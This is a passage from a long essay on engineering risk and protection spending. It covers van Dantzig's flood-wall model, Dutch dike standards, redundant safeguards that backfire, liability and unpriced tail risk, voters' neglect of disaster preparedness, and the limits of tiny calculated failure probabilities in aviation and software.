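Cases in which people heeded a warning are just as easy to overlook. South of Fukushima, the owner of the Tokai No. 2 nuclear plant raised the wall around its seawater pumps to 6.1 metres after local officials published a new tsunami estimate. The work was almost finished when the 2011 tsunami arrived at about 5.4 metres. Water got in through an unfinished section and stopped one pump, but the other two kept running and the reactor shut down safely. Few people outside the industry have heard of this. The Onagawa plant is famous only because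 the water came within a metre of flooding it. A plant whose wall no wave ever reached would be less well known than either, and the wall would look like wasted money.

A better sample starts with a list of systems that someone made without knowing which would fail. The NTSB published a similar list in a press release after the Baltimore collapse. It named 68 other bridges, with 30 owners in 19 states, that were all designed before the 1991 guidance and had no current assessment (NTSB, 2025). By November 2025 every owner had replied, and 20 of them had either found a bridge above AASHTO's threshold or not finished the calculation. Maryland's authority, which owns other bridges, was among the 20. The missing calculation was therefore common across agencies.

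This list is also biased, in the opposite direction, because it includes only bridges that are still standing. It shows how many owners had not calculated their risk, but not how many would have found it too high. For these 68 bridges, that will be known once the calculations are finished. For aircraft parts, someone could check what became of every problem that Boeing's review board judged harmless in 2007, including those nobody has had a reason to reopen.

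## The cost of protection and who pays for rare disasters

$93 million for a set of dolphins looked cheap after the Key Bridge collapsed, but beforehand the owner would have had to weigh it against every other use of the money, including protection against disasters that never came. To judge whether an owner spent too little, we need to know how much protection was worth buying. Dutch mathematicians worked out a way to calculate this in the 1950s.

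### How high to build a flood wall

On 1 February 1953 the sea broke through dikes in the southwestern Netherlands and killed more than 1,800 people. Dutch engineers had traditionally built dikes to hold back the highest flood yet seen at each place, which is also roughly how TEPCO chose its first design tsunami. But in 1939 the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder studied fifty years of high tides at Hook of Holland and found no sign of an upper limit. The yearly chance of a higher tide fell by about the same percentage with each extra centimetre of height.

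If no dike can be perfectly safe, someone has to decide how safe to make it. Van Dantzig's answer for the government's Delta Committee, in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956), was to choose the height that minimizes the cost of the dike plus the expected cost of future floods.

In a simplified version of his model, a city adds *h* metres of wall at a cost of *k* per metre. The yearly chance of a flood is *p*₀ now and *p*₀e^(−*ah*) once the wall stands, where *a* measures how quickly extra height reduces the danger. A flood does damage *V*. If money earns interest at a rate *d*, the city would have to set aside the expected yearly loss divided by *d* to cover all future floods. The total cost is therefore

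C(*h*) = *kh* + *p*₀e^(−*ah*)*V*/*d*

The lowest point is where one more sliver of wall costs exactly as much as it saves:

*k* − *a* *p*₀e^(−*ah*)*V*/*d* = 0

Rearranging gives the best yearly flood probability:

*p** = *kd*/(*aV*)

Suppose a metre of wall costs $50 million, interest is 4 percent, a flood would do $10 billion of damage, and the current chance of a flood is 1 in 100 a year. If *a* is 2, the best flood probability is 1 in 10,000 a year, which takes 2.30 metres of wall. At that height, another centimetre would cost $500,000, or $20,000 a year in interest. It would remove about 2 percent of an expected loss of $1 million a year, which is also $20,000. Any further centimetre would save less than it cost.

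If *a* is 1, each metre does less good. The city should then build 3.91 metres and still accept a higher flood probability, 1 in 5,000. The trouble is that it may not know which value of *a* is right. These are the total costs of each wall, in millions of dollars:

| Wall | Total cost if *a* = 2 | Total cost if *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.30 m | 140 | 365 |
| 3.91 m | 197 | 246 |

If *a* is 1, the low wall costs about $119 million more than necessary, because it leaves a flood probability of 1 in 1,000 and raises the expected losses from $25 million to $250 million. If *a* is 2, the high wall wastes some concrete and costs about $56 million more than necessary (the totals in the table are rounded).

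Whether it is more expensive to build too high or too low depends on figures such as the damage a flood would do. If that damage is only $1 billion, the best wall is 1.15 or 1.61 metres high, depending on *a*. Building too high then costs about $8 million extra, compared with about $6 million for building too low. The choice of wall when *a* is unknown also depends on the decision rule, and minimising expected cost is only one of several.

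Van Dantzig had the same trouble with real dikes. His colleagues first estimated that each extra 21 centimetres of height halved the chance of a higher tide, then raised this to 25 centimetres after studying the type of storm that seemed to cause the worst floods. In the notation above, *a* fell from about 3.3 to 2.8. He was also unsure how fast the land was sinking and what interest rate to use, and found it hard to see why the safety of later generations should depend on the rate at one "rather haphazardly chosen moment". Under the least favourable values he considered realistic, the dike would have to withstand 6.73 metres of water, up from 4.25. He thought that combination rather pessimistic and suggested about 6 metres.

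The 6.73-metre figure also includes a doubling of the damage, to allow for deaths and other losses that are hard to price. For the 1953 flood, this would put the value of each life at about a million guilders (the paper gives 100,000, apparently a slip). With van Dantzig's figures, the doubling adds only about 27 centimetres to the dike, because the best height depends on the logarithm of the damage. A planner who badly misjudges the damage may therefore still build a dike of nearly the right height, but a mistake about *a* can change the height by metres.

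He had a deeper doubt about adding expected losses to building costs at all. Almost anyone would rather spend a million guilders on a dike than lose a million to a flood, which also brings disease, shock and disorder. And if enough of the country flooded, the rest might lack the means to reclaim it. He thought the authorities should choose a multiplier to account for all this, because scientists had no way to calculate one.

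### What the Dutch require now

The Delta Committee's calculations put the best flood probability for central Holland at 8 in a million a year, according to PBL, a Dutch government research agency. The committee instead recommended 1 in 10,000, about twelve times higher. It considered the calculation very uncertain, and it expected dikes to have some strength left above their design water level and a flood to do less than the maximum damage. *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding*, an account of later work, argues more generally that such a choice is ultimately political because some losses are not material.

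Van Dantzig's formula is still useful. In *Risk-Aware Updating of Reliability Standards for Flood Defences*, den Heijer, van Gelder and Kok (2025) adapted it to allow for waves, sinking land and economic growth. For 73 stretches of dike, their results agreed well with the much more complex calculations behind the current Dutch standards.

But a standard that is right when lawmakers adopt it becomes outdated. CPB's *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (2009) points out that if the flood probability stays fixed while the economy grows, the expected loss rises. The probability should fall as the property behind the dike becomes more valuable. At the growth rate the Dutch assumed, 1.9 percent a year, the damage a flood would cause doubles in about 37 years, and the best flood probability halves.

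The present standards took effect in 2017, and every primary flood defence must meet them by 2050. As the expert network ENW explains, they begin with a limit on individual risk. Nobody behind a dike should face more than a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood, where

individual risk = flood probability × share of those present who die × (1 − share evacuated)

In a large, deep polder (land below water level, enclosed by dikes), a flood might kill 1 percent of the people who stayed. If nobody evacuated, the flood probability could be no higher than 1 in 1,000. A small, deep polder can fill so fast that 10 percent die, which lowers the limit to 1 in 10,000.

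Planners then did a cost-benefit analysis in the style of van Dantzig, counting each death as a loss of €6.7 million. Where this gave a lower flood probability than the individual limit, it became the basis for the standard. The individual limit was stricter for about a third of the 234 stretches of dike. The Dutch have therefore decided to spend more on those stretches than the expected loss justifies, even with lives included. The extra protection is over-engineering by that measure, but I find it hard to call it an engineering mistake, because they chose it openly to give everyone the same minimum of safety.

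### Unused capacity

Much over-engineering has no such reason. In *Utilization of structural steel in buildings*, Moynihan and Allwood (2014) examined more than 10,000 beams in 23 steel-framed designs from leading British engineering firms. On average, the beams used less than half of their capacity. Most of this spare strength is on top of the margin that design codes require.

The University of Cambridge's *Better building through design*, a summary of the research, says that the industry uses the extra steel to keep labour costs down, so the steel isn't proof that engineers are too cautious. A firm might, for example, use one size of beam across a whole floor because choosing each beam separately takes longer. The codes allow this because they set a minimum strength but no maximum. If the steel costs less than the labour it saves, the choice makes financial sense for the builder and the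 unneeded strength is a by-product, but making the steel emits carbon dioxide, which harms everyone else.

Spare strength in a beam lets it carry a heavier load, but it may not help if a connection breaks or a truck knocks out a column. Engineers may overprotect against failures named in codes and underprotect against others, because a designer has to show that each beam passes the code's tests, but often nobody asks about a failure the code leaves out.

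Dutch dikes offer some support for this idea. According to Dutch Water Sector, a trade publication, the old standard concerned the height of water a dike might face, while the new one also covers the chance that the dike fails. Under the old standard, a dike manager had less reason to worry about seepage underneath. The new standard still has a gap, because the law limits the probability of a flood, and making a flood less harmful does not help a manager comply. For example, a dike with a clay core breaches more slowly than one made of sand and lets less water through, but Den Heijer and colleagues warn that such measures tend to get dropped because they don't count toward compliance.

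Other evidence fits less well. The 1970s code did not mention ship collisions, yet the Key Bridge's designers built barriers against them. The Bureau of Reclamation's teams greatly overestimated foundation failures and underestimated sliding, though they had listed both. The steel survey can't settle the question because it measured only one kind of protection. A test would need to compare, across a sample of structures, the owner's spending on protection against each failure mode with the expected loss that remained.

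The same comparison can be made between whole fields, using the cost of each life saved. If governments spread their money well, the last dollar spent on rail safety would save about as many lives as the last dollar spent on factory safety. Van Dantzig noticed instead that the state spent very large sums per life in a few cases that caught the public imagination, and refused small sums that would have saved many people elsewhere. He gave no figures. In a hypothetical case, an agency spends $50 million per life saved on one hazard and refuses to spend $1 million per life on another. By moving the money, it could save 50 people for every one it saves now.

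For rare disasters, such comparisons are only as accurate as the probabilities they use. Suppose analysts put the chance of an accident at 1 in a million a year when it is really 1 in 100,000. A safeguard that prevents it will appear to cost ten times as much per life saved as it really does, and a reviewer looking for waste may cut it first.

### Protection that adds failures

A safeguard can also cause the accident it is meant to prevent. *Meltdown Proof*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes how this happened at the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan. Designers added a zirconium liner to guard against a meltdown if the coolant stopped flowing. In 1966 a piece of the liner came loose and blocked about 97 percent of the coolant to two fuel assemblies, which partly melted.

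In terms of expected loss, a safeguard is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents exceeds the harm it adds plus its price. A device that removes a 1-in-10,000 chance of a meltdown but adds a 1-in-5,000 chance of causing one makes a meltdown more likely. An analyst who counts only the accidents it prevents will miss this and recommend it.

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this thinking to people. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US government to post more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could reduce security. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, sets out his three reasons:

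- The guards may not be independent of one another, so that a common-cause failure defeats them together. One guard who secretly helps the attackers could do this. If 1 guard in 1,000 is disloyal, a force of 5 has a 0.5 percent chance of including one, and a force of 50 has nearly a 5 percent chance.
- Each guard may make less effort because others are watching, which Sagan calls shirking.
- Managers who feel safer may take more risks. Boeing's reliance on the second lug of the MD-11's engine mount looks like an example.

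Norman adds that conscientious workers will defeat a safeguard that gets in the way of their jobs, for example by propping open a locked door. The Genesis spacecraft crashed because switches were installed upside down, an error that more than 100 reviewers missed. Norman suggests this as an example of shirking. He may be right, but diligent reviewers could also have missed such a subtle error.

How much shirking matters depends on how strong it is. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, tested Sagan's model by changing one assumption. If each of *n* guards has a chance *e* of stopping an attack, the chance that the force stops it is

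E = 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

A lone guard starts with a 75 percent chance. In Sagan's version, every added guard takes 15 percentage points off each colleague's chance. Bunn instead reduced it by 15 percent, or by 5 percent, of its current value. The results for up to six guards are:

| Guards | Minus 15 points each | Minus 15 percent each | Minus 5 percent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
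| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A sixth guard is disastrous under Sagan's numbers but merely unnecessary under Bunn's. Bunn considers his numbers more plausible because so many sites employ large forces, and the people who run them presumably don't believe that six guards are worthless. But by Sagan's account, officials add guards partly to show that they are doing something, so large forces are poor evidence that extra guards improve security.

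Adding guards can also make each guard more effective. Guards at some US nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be outgunned. A larger force might persuade them to stay, and would allow a rule that no one works alone in the most sensitive places. Bunn recommends settling the matter with mock attacks, which nuclear sites already stage.

The simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about failures that defeat all the guards at once. But a simulation only shows what follows from its assumptions, so it can't supply the missing measurements. I think Sagan's argument is a good reason to ask how a new safeguard could fail, but it doesn't justify refusing one without checking.

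### Losses that fall on other people

So far the city has paid for both the wall and the flood damage, but often the owner who buys the protection would bear only part of the loss. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, describes an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage. The company can lose no more than its assets, whatever a court awards, so it has little reason to prevent damage beyond $100 million. This is *unpriced tail risk*, meaning tail risk whose cost does not fall on those who decide how much protection to buy.

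Suppose a company owns the flood wall, and must pay for any flood damage up to the limit of its assets. If it minimizes its own costs, it will put its assets in van Dantzig's formula where the damage should go. With *a* equal to 2, the results are:

| Most the owner can lose | Wall it builds | Yearly chance of a flood |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 2.30 m | 1 in 10,000 |
| $1 billion | 1.15 m | 1 in 1,000 |
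| $100 million | none | 1 in 100 |

The owner with $1 billion saves about $35 million over the long run by building 1.15 metres of wall instead of 2.30, but this adds about $200 million to its neighbours' expected losses. The owner has judged the flood correctly, so a better estimate would not change the wall it builds.

The example leaves out what the people who run the company stand to lose. A disaster can end their careers, ruin their reputations and sometimes kill them, so they will probably want more protection than they would if they considered only the company's finances.

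Liability caps work like limited assets. If a law limits the owner's liability to $1 billion, even a rich owner has a reason to build only 1.15 metres. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act has limited the nuclear industry's liability since 1957. A legislature may want a cap to start an industry that investors would otherwise avoid, but regulators then have to replace the incentive that the cap removes.

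An owner's incentive to build the full wall also depends on the liability rule. The table assumes strict liability, under which the owner pays for any flood, whatever precautions it took. Under a negligence rule, an owner who took proper care pays nothing. Shavell shows that this strengthens the incentive, because an owner who builds the full wall can avoid all liability. In the example, an owner with more than about $3.7 billion would build it, as long as the courts treated 2.30 metres as proper care. An owner with $1 billion would still find it cheaper to build the lower wall and risk being sued.

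Insurance may not solve the problem. Shavell concludes that an owner with $1 billion who could cause $10 billion of damage may reasonably buy none, because nine tenths of the premium for full coverage would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people. If the owner does buy insurance, the effect on safety depends on what the insurer can observe. An insurer can check whether a plant has installed a safety device and lower the premium accordingly. But it can't easily tell how well the plant trains its operators, so a fully insured owner has less reason to train them well.

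If a policy excludes floods, the insurer won't pay for flood damage and has no reason to inspect the owner's flood wall or charge more if it is low. The owner therefore also gets no warning from the insurer before a flood.

A government can require owners to carry insurance or hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such rules can shut out small firms whose work would have been worth the risk, and that compulsory insurance can make owners less careful where insurers can't observe what they do.

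### Votes for relief

Elected officials decide on much of the protection against floods and storms, but they may leave office long before a disaster happens. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied whether US voters reward them for preparing by comparing federal spending in some 3,000 counties with the results of the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief, but spending on preparedness had no detectable effect.

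Over roughly the same period, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. The estimate rests on a modest statistical relationship: 1 percent more preparedness spending went with about 0.1 percent less damage later. Because yearly damage was about 85 times as large as preparedness spending, even a small percentage reduction was worth a lot of money. The margin of error is wide, and the true saving could be a quarter of the estimate, which would still make preparedness a good investment. The estimate is also an average for past projects, so additional spending might prevent less damage per dollar.

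Why voters behave this way is less clear. Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons, including that relief often arrives as a payment to a particular person, while nobody can see the damage that a flood channel prevented. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't care. In their national surveys, a large majority of Americans supported more spending on prevention, even at the expense of other programmes, and preferred it to relief. People also said they would reward a candidate more for prevention. Survey respondents don't have to act on their answers, but local and state ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures.

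The two findings are compatible if voters like prevention but seldom hear about it. Gilens and colleagues cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. A politician with that belief has little reason to advertise a new levee, and voters can't reward what they don't know about. If this is the explanation, publicity would help, but it would do much less if voters already knew about the levee and ignored it. In both cases, an official with an accurate estimate of the flood risk still gains more votes by waiting for the flood than by preparing for it.

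### Telling a bad estimate from a bad incentive

An inquiry that finds a wall 1.15 metres high where 2.30 was needed can't tell from the height alone why the wall was too low. The planners may have thought a flood would do $1 billion of damage when it would do $10 billion, or they may have known the correct figure but worked for an owner who would pay only the first billion. The formula gives the same height in both cases, so the inquiry would need to see the damage estimate the planners wrote down before they chose the height.

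A bad incentive can cause a bad estimate. An owner who would not pay for a disaster has little reason to pay for a study of it, so the team may have a poor estimate or none. The incentive can also bias the estimate directly, as it apparently did with NASA's booster failure rates. But even a team that forecasts well will underprotect if its employer is indifferent to the loss.

Setting a standard in law, as the Dutch have done, takes part of the decision away from the people who gain by waiting, but it doesn't guarantee the money. The government's Delta Programme expects its measures to cost about €38 billion between 2015 and 2050, against a budget of about €29 billion. In September 2026, Nationaal Deltaprogramma's *Deltaprogramma 2027* (2026) kept the 2050 goal for flood protection and called for a more intensive effort. Gore-Langton's *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner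 warns* (2026) reports that the commissioner, Co Verdaas, said spending on flood defences, fresh water and climate adaptation must at least double from its present 1 percent of national income. The €9 billion gap arose largely because planners misjudged how many dikes need work. Now that they have published the figure, leaving the gap open would be underfunding rather than misjudgment.

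## Why a small calculated probability may be too low

Even an owner who would bear the whole loss and can afford protection has to rely on someone's estimate of the risk. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion and a safety report puts its probability at one in a billion a year. The expected loss is then $10 a year, and almost no protection is worth buying. If the true probability is one in a million, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. Honest, careful analysts can make an error this large because of what their calculation leaves out.

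### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that nobody should take the one-in-a-billion figure at face value. Let X be the disaster, and let A mean that the report's argument is sound. The analysts have calculated P(X|A), the probability of the disaster if their argument is sound. They can't have allowed for a flaw in the whole argument, because that would take a further argument, which might also be flawed. The owner needs P(X), the probability all things considered:

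P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The formula is a basic rule of probability, so any dispute has to be about the numbers. Ord and colleagues need two premises: that careful arguments turn out to be flawed far more often than once in a billion, and that a flawed safety argument leaves the disaster much more likely than the report's figure. In their example, the report has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening if it is:

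P(X) ≈ 1/1,000,000,000 + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/1,000,000

This is a thousand times the report's figure. If the disaster happened, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the report was flawed.

The evidence for the premise about flawed arguments is good, though indirect. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Some retractions are for misconduct, but many papers with honest errors are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of statistical results contained errors, but most were rounding or copying mistakes, and few mistakes of that kind would make a dangerous design look safe.

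A safety argument can fail in its theory, its model or its arithmetic. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 knew the right theory but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

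The more steps an argument has, the more chances there are for an error. Before physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York switched on a new particle collider, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could turn the whole planet into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in its argument. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed, more than a million times the risk it calculated.

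Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the safety analysis after the collider had been running for five years. The analysis treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are safe, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion a year. The case supports the claim that experts miss flaws, but it gives less support to the claim that a flaw means danger, since the corrected limit was lower than the original.

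### How much depends on the unknown term

Ord and colleagues chose 1 in 1,000 for P(X|not A) as an illustration, and they admit that hardly anyone knows what value to use. The table changes this probability and keeps their other figures.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
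| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Depending on this one value, the report's figure is too low by a factor of 100,000 or not too low at all.

They applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider, a much bigger machine near Geneva, shortly before it began work. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running it, and the safety argument had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, then P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it too bold to assume a value that low without a substantive argument. This is fair, but nobody had justified a higher value either. Their conclusion depends on putting the burden of proof on the people who want to run the machine, which is easier to defend when everyone on Earth could die than when one factory could be lost.

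Past failures can supply the missing value when a system resembles older ones. Take the Shuttle managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 per flight. Suppose a reader in 1985 had thought it 90 percent likely to be sound, and otherwise fell back on Feynman's rough figure of 1 in 50 for mature rockets:

(0.9 × 1/100,000) + (0.1 × 1/50) ≈ 1/500

That is 200 times the managers' estimate, even for a reader who mostly trusted them. A machine with no predecessors has no past record to use instead, so the owner can tell from the formula that the calculated probability is too low but can't get a better estimate from it.

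### Objections to the formula

Ord and colleagues argue that a flaw in the report's argument could as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher when the estimate is middling, but not when it is tiny. An estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, but it can rise by far more. They are right that the correction should be upward, but it may be small, since a P(X|not A) of one in a million only doubles the estimate.

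They argue that the reasoning does not forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can completely rule out that doing so would cause a disaster. Because no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to the end of the world, *not* dropping it is just as likely to be fatal, and the two risks cancel. This argument depends on first judging which mechanisms are plausible, and people can get that wrong too. The difficulty seldom arises in engineering, where everyone agrees that a dam can break.

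Ord and colleagues accept that their formula also applies to their own paper, but show that this makes little difference. If there is only a 10 percent chance that they are right to raise an estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, the combined estimate is still about one in 10 million.

A more practical worry is that no safety argument could ever be good enough, because each new one might also be flawed. They reply that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. If each argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the overall risk in their example drops to about 2 in a billion. Physicists took a similar approach to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create black holes. They argued that any such black holes would evaporate and, in case that was wrong, also showed that black holes able to consume the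 Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. But the arithmetic works only if the arguments are independent, and two teams who learned from the same textbook may make the same mistake.

### Safeguards that fail together

Backup equipment has the same weakness as a backup argument. Suppose each of two safeguards fails 1 time in 1,000 when operators need it. If the failures are independent, both fail together one time in a million. Now suppose that 5 percent of each safeguard's failures are common-cause failures, from a flood in the room they share, for example. With *p* for the failure probability and *β* for the shared fraction,

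P(both fail) ≈ *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

Shared failures contribute 0.05 × 0.001, or 1 in 20,000, and independent failures add less than one in a million. The pair therefore fails about fifty times as often as it would if all failures were independent. Adding a third safeguard in the same room would cut the estimate that assumes independence to one in a billion, but the real probability would stay near 1 in 20,000.

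Engineers would have to reduce the shared fraction to about 0.1 percent to make the shared term as small as the independent one. By the rule of three, they would need about 3,000 recorded failures, none of them shared, to demonstrate this. The same calculation applies to safety arguments. If two arguments share 5 percent of their flaws, the overall risk in the earlier example is about 50 in a billion instead of 2 in a billion.

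Separate rooms and power supplies can keep two pumps from failing together, but not two copies of a computer program with the same bug. Some designers have therefore asked separate teams to write versions of the same program, then chosen the output by majority vote. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli describe a test of this idea by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000, and versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

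This can happen even if the programmers did not copy one another. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version gets an input wrong, another is more likely to get it wrong too. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each version fails on 7 percent of those and on nothing else. Each version then fails on 7 inputs in 10,000 overall. Two versions fail together on 49 inputs in a million, a hundred times the rate if their failures were independent. In the experiments that Littlewood and Strigini reviewed, extra versions did improve reliability, but by much less than independence would imply.

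Testing may not reveal that versions of a program fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the real rate is once in 10 million hours, engineers could test the system for a century and still have a better than 90 percent chance of never seeing a joint failure.

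The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for aircraft makers, counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the maker can show that they are independent. The maker has to look for shared causes such as fire, leaking fluid, loss of power and maintenance mistakes, including faults in one system that could damage anything next to it.

### Small risks that add up

Even a correct estimate for each failure mode can mislead people about the whole system. If a plant has 100 independent failure modes, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring in a given year, the chance of at least one that year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. A team reviewing the modes one at a time could correctly call each one unlikely, yet the plant would have a failure about once a decade.

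Shared causes make backups more likely to fail together, but here they reduce the chance of at least one failure. If all 100 failures always happened together, that chance would be only 1 in 1,000, though the combined event would probably be far worse. However the failures are related, the chance of at least one can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, which is 10 percent. An analyst who doesn't know how they are related can therefore use the sum as an upper limit, provided the list of failures is complete.

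Aviation's best-known safety limit came from dividing a total risk among many possible failures. According to the FAA, British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems. They therefore allowed a total risk of one in 10 million per flight hour for all system failures together. Checking that total for every aircraft would have been too laborious, so they assumed that no design had more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, one in a billion per flight hour. If a modern aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, all at the limit, the total would be ten times what the regulators originally allowed.

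### A standard too strict to test

The FAA still uses the one-in-a-billion figure for failures that would kill more than one person, usually by destroying the aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini note that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of suffering the failure at least once in 30 years. They consider the requirement reasonable because each aircraft has many critical systems.

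Nobody can confirm by testing that a system fails no more than once per billion flight hours on average. By the rule of three, that would take about 3 billion flight hours (340,000 years) without a failure, and a thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would need a thousand years to complete them. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a standard ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Ten copies of such a system running continuously would take about 114,000 years on average to produce a single failure, and one failure would still be too few for a reliable estimate.

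Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what a clean test should lead an engineer to expect. If she starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for *t* hours without failing, she should put the chance of another *s* clean hours at

*t*/(*t* + *s*)

After a billion hours of testing without a failure, the odds of another billion without one would be only even. After a thousand hours, a test length a project might manage, the chance of a billion failure-free hours to follow would be about one in a million. Good reasons to trust the system before the test would justify more confidence, but most of that confidence would then come from those reasons rather than from the test.

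A good track record isn't enough either. Suppose a firm has built ten systems by the same method, all of them ultra-reliable. If we again start with no opinion, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an 11 in 12 chance that the eleventh will be as good. That is encouraging for most purposes, but it leaves about an 8 percent chance that the new system falls short.

Repairing bugs during the test helps less as testing goes on, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up early. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, engineers had found 40 failures after 6,380 units of running time, and the estimated average time to the next failure was 289. Raising that average to 1,054 took 74,364 units. Butler and Finelli extended similar trends for six programs and calculated that testers would need between about 45,000 and 680,000 years to find the last bug that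 kept a program from meeting the target.

Faster computers have eased part of the problem. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that engineers could now simulate very long tests cheaply. But the result is only as trustworthy as the simulator and the program that decides whether each output is correct. In the earlier formula, a billion simulated hours can make P(X|A) very small without reducing P(not A) much. Littlewood and Strigini still stood by their basic conclusion, but they denied having set a fixed limit on what engineers can show. A protection system of a few lines of code, for example, is much easier to check than a national air traffic network.

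The protection system of a proposed British reactor was supposed to fail less than once in a billion demands, a requirement a hundred times stricter than the one for the Sizewell B reactor about twenty years earlier.

### What regulators require instead

Because the number can't be tested, the FAA doesn't rely on it alone. Its rules forbid any design in which one failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable the maker thinks that failure is. The rules make a narrow exception for failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree won't happen, but makers may not use probability calculations to claim it. For combinations of failures, the maker calculates a probability, defends its data and assumptions, and adds a judgment based on engineering experience. A calculated probability of one in a billion does not satisfy the FAA if experience shows that the failure can occur.

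Makers use *development assurance* for software and other systems too complex to test completely. They write down what the system must do, check that these requirements are complete, and verify at each stage that the design meets them. The more harm a malfunction could do, the more rigorous the checks must be.

The FAA's current rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), in effect since that September, also limits hidden failures, such as a jammed backup valve that may give no sign of trouble until the main valve fails. Older rules allowed the FAA to certify an aircraft in which a hidden failure and one more could together cause a catastrophe, and the agency says that weak standards for hidden failures had contributed to accidents and other incidents. Makers must now remove such combinations where practical. Where they can't, the chance that the hidden failure is present must be no more than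 1 in 1,000, and the chance of the second failure no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. The combination must still meet the one-in-a-billion limit, so if the backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having already failed, the main part must fail no more than about once in a million hours.

All this makes a catastrophe less likely, but it does not show that any particular system's failure probability is as low as one in a billion. The FAA does not consider it feasible at present to assign probabilities to mistakes by pilots or mechanics, so the calculation can't properly include them. Littlewood and Strigini complained that the software standard of the time required a very low failure probability but accepted evidence that could not establish it. Looking back in 2011, they added that the industry had collected little evidence on how well its recommended practices worked. The FAA answers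 that decades of service have shown the resulting safety to be acceptable. That record is a good reason to keep using the method for aircraft like those already flying, but a weaker reason to rely on it for new designs.

### Margins for what the analysis missed

Another response is to assume that the calculation has missed some risks and to leave a margin for them. Space programmes routinely hold reserves of money, time and weight, but Benjamin and colleagues point out that the programmes have not usually kept a similar margin for safety. An analyst who calculates a risk of 1 in 100 and reports that the design meets a limit of 1 in 100 is assuming that the unknown risks are zero. In 2014 NASA's safety advisory panel asked for the calculated risk of the agency's new Moon rocket and crew capsule to be below the highest acceptable risk by a "healthy margin".

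Benjamin and colleagues suggest how large the margin should be. They express the risk that an analysis misses or underrates as a multiple, *r*, of the risk it includes. To meet a limit *L*, the calculated risk must then be no more than

*L*/(1 + *r*)

The last column below applies this to a limit of 1 in 100.

| Type of system | *r* | Highest acceptable calculated risk |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights, with the risk no longer falling | 0 | 1 in 100 |
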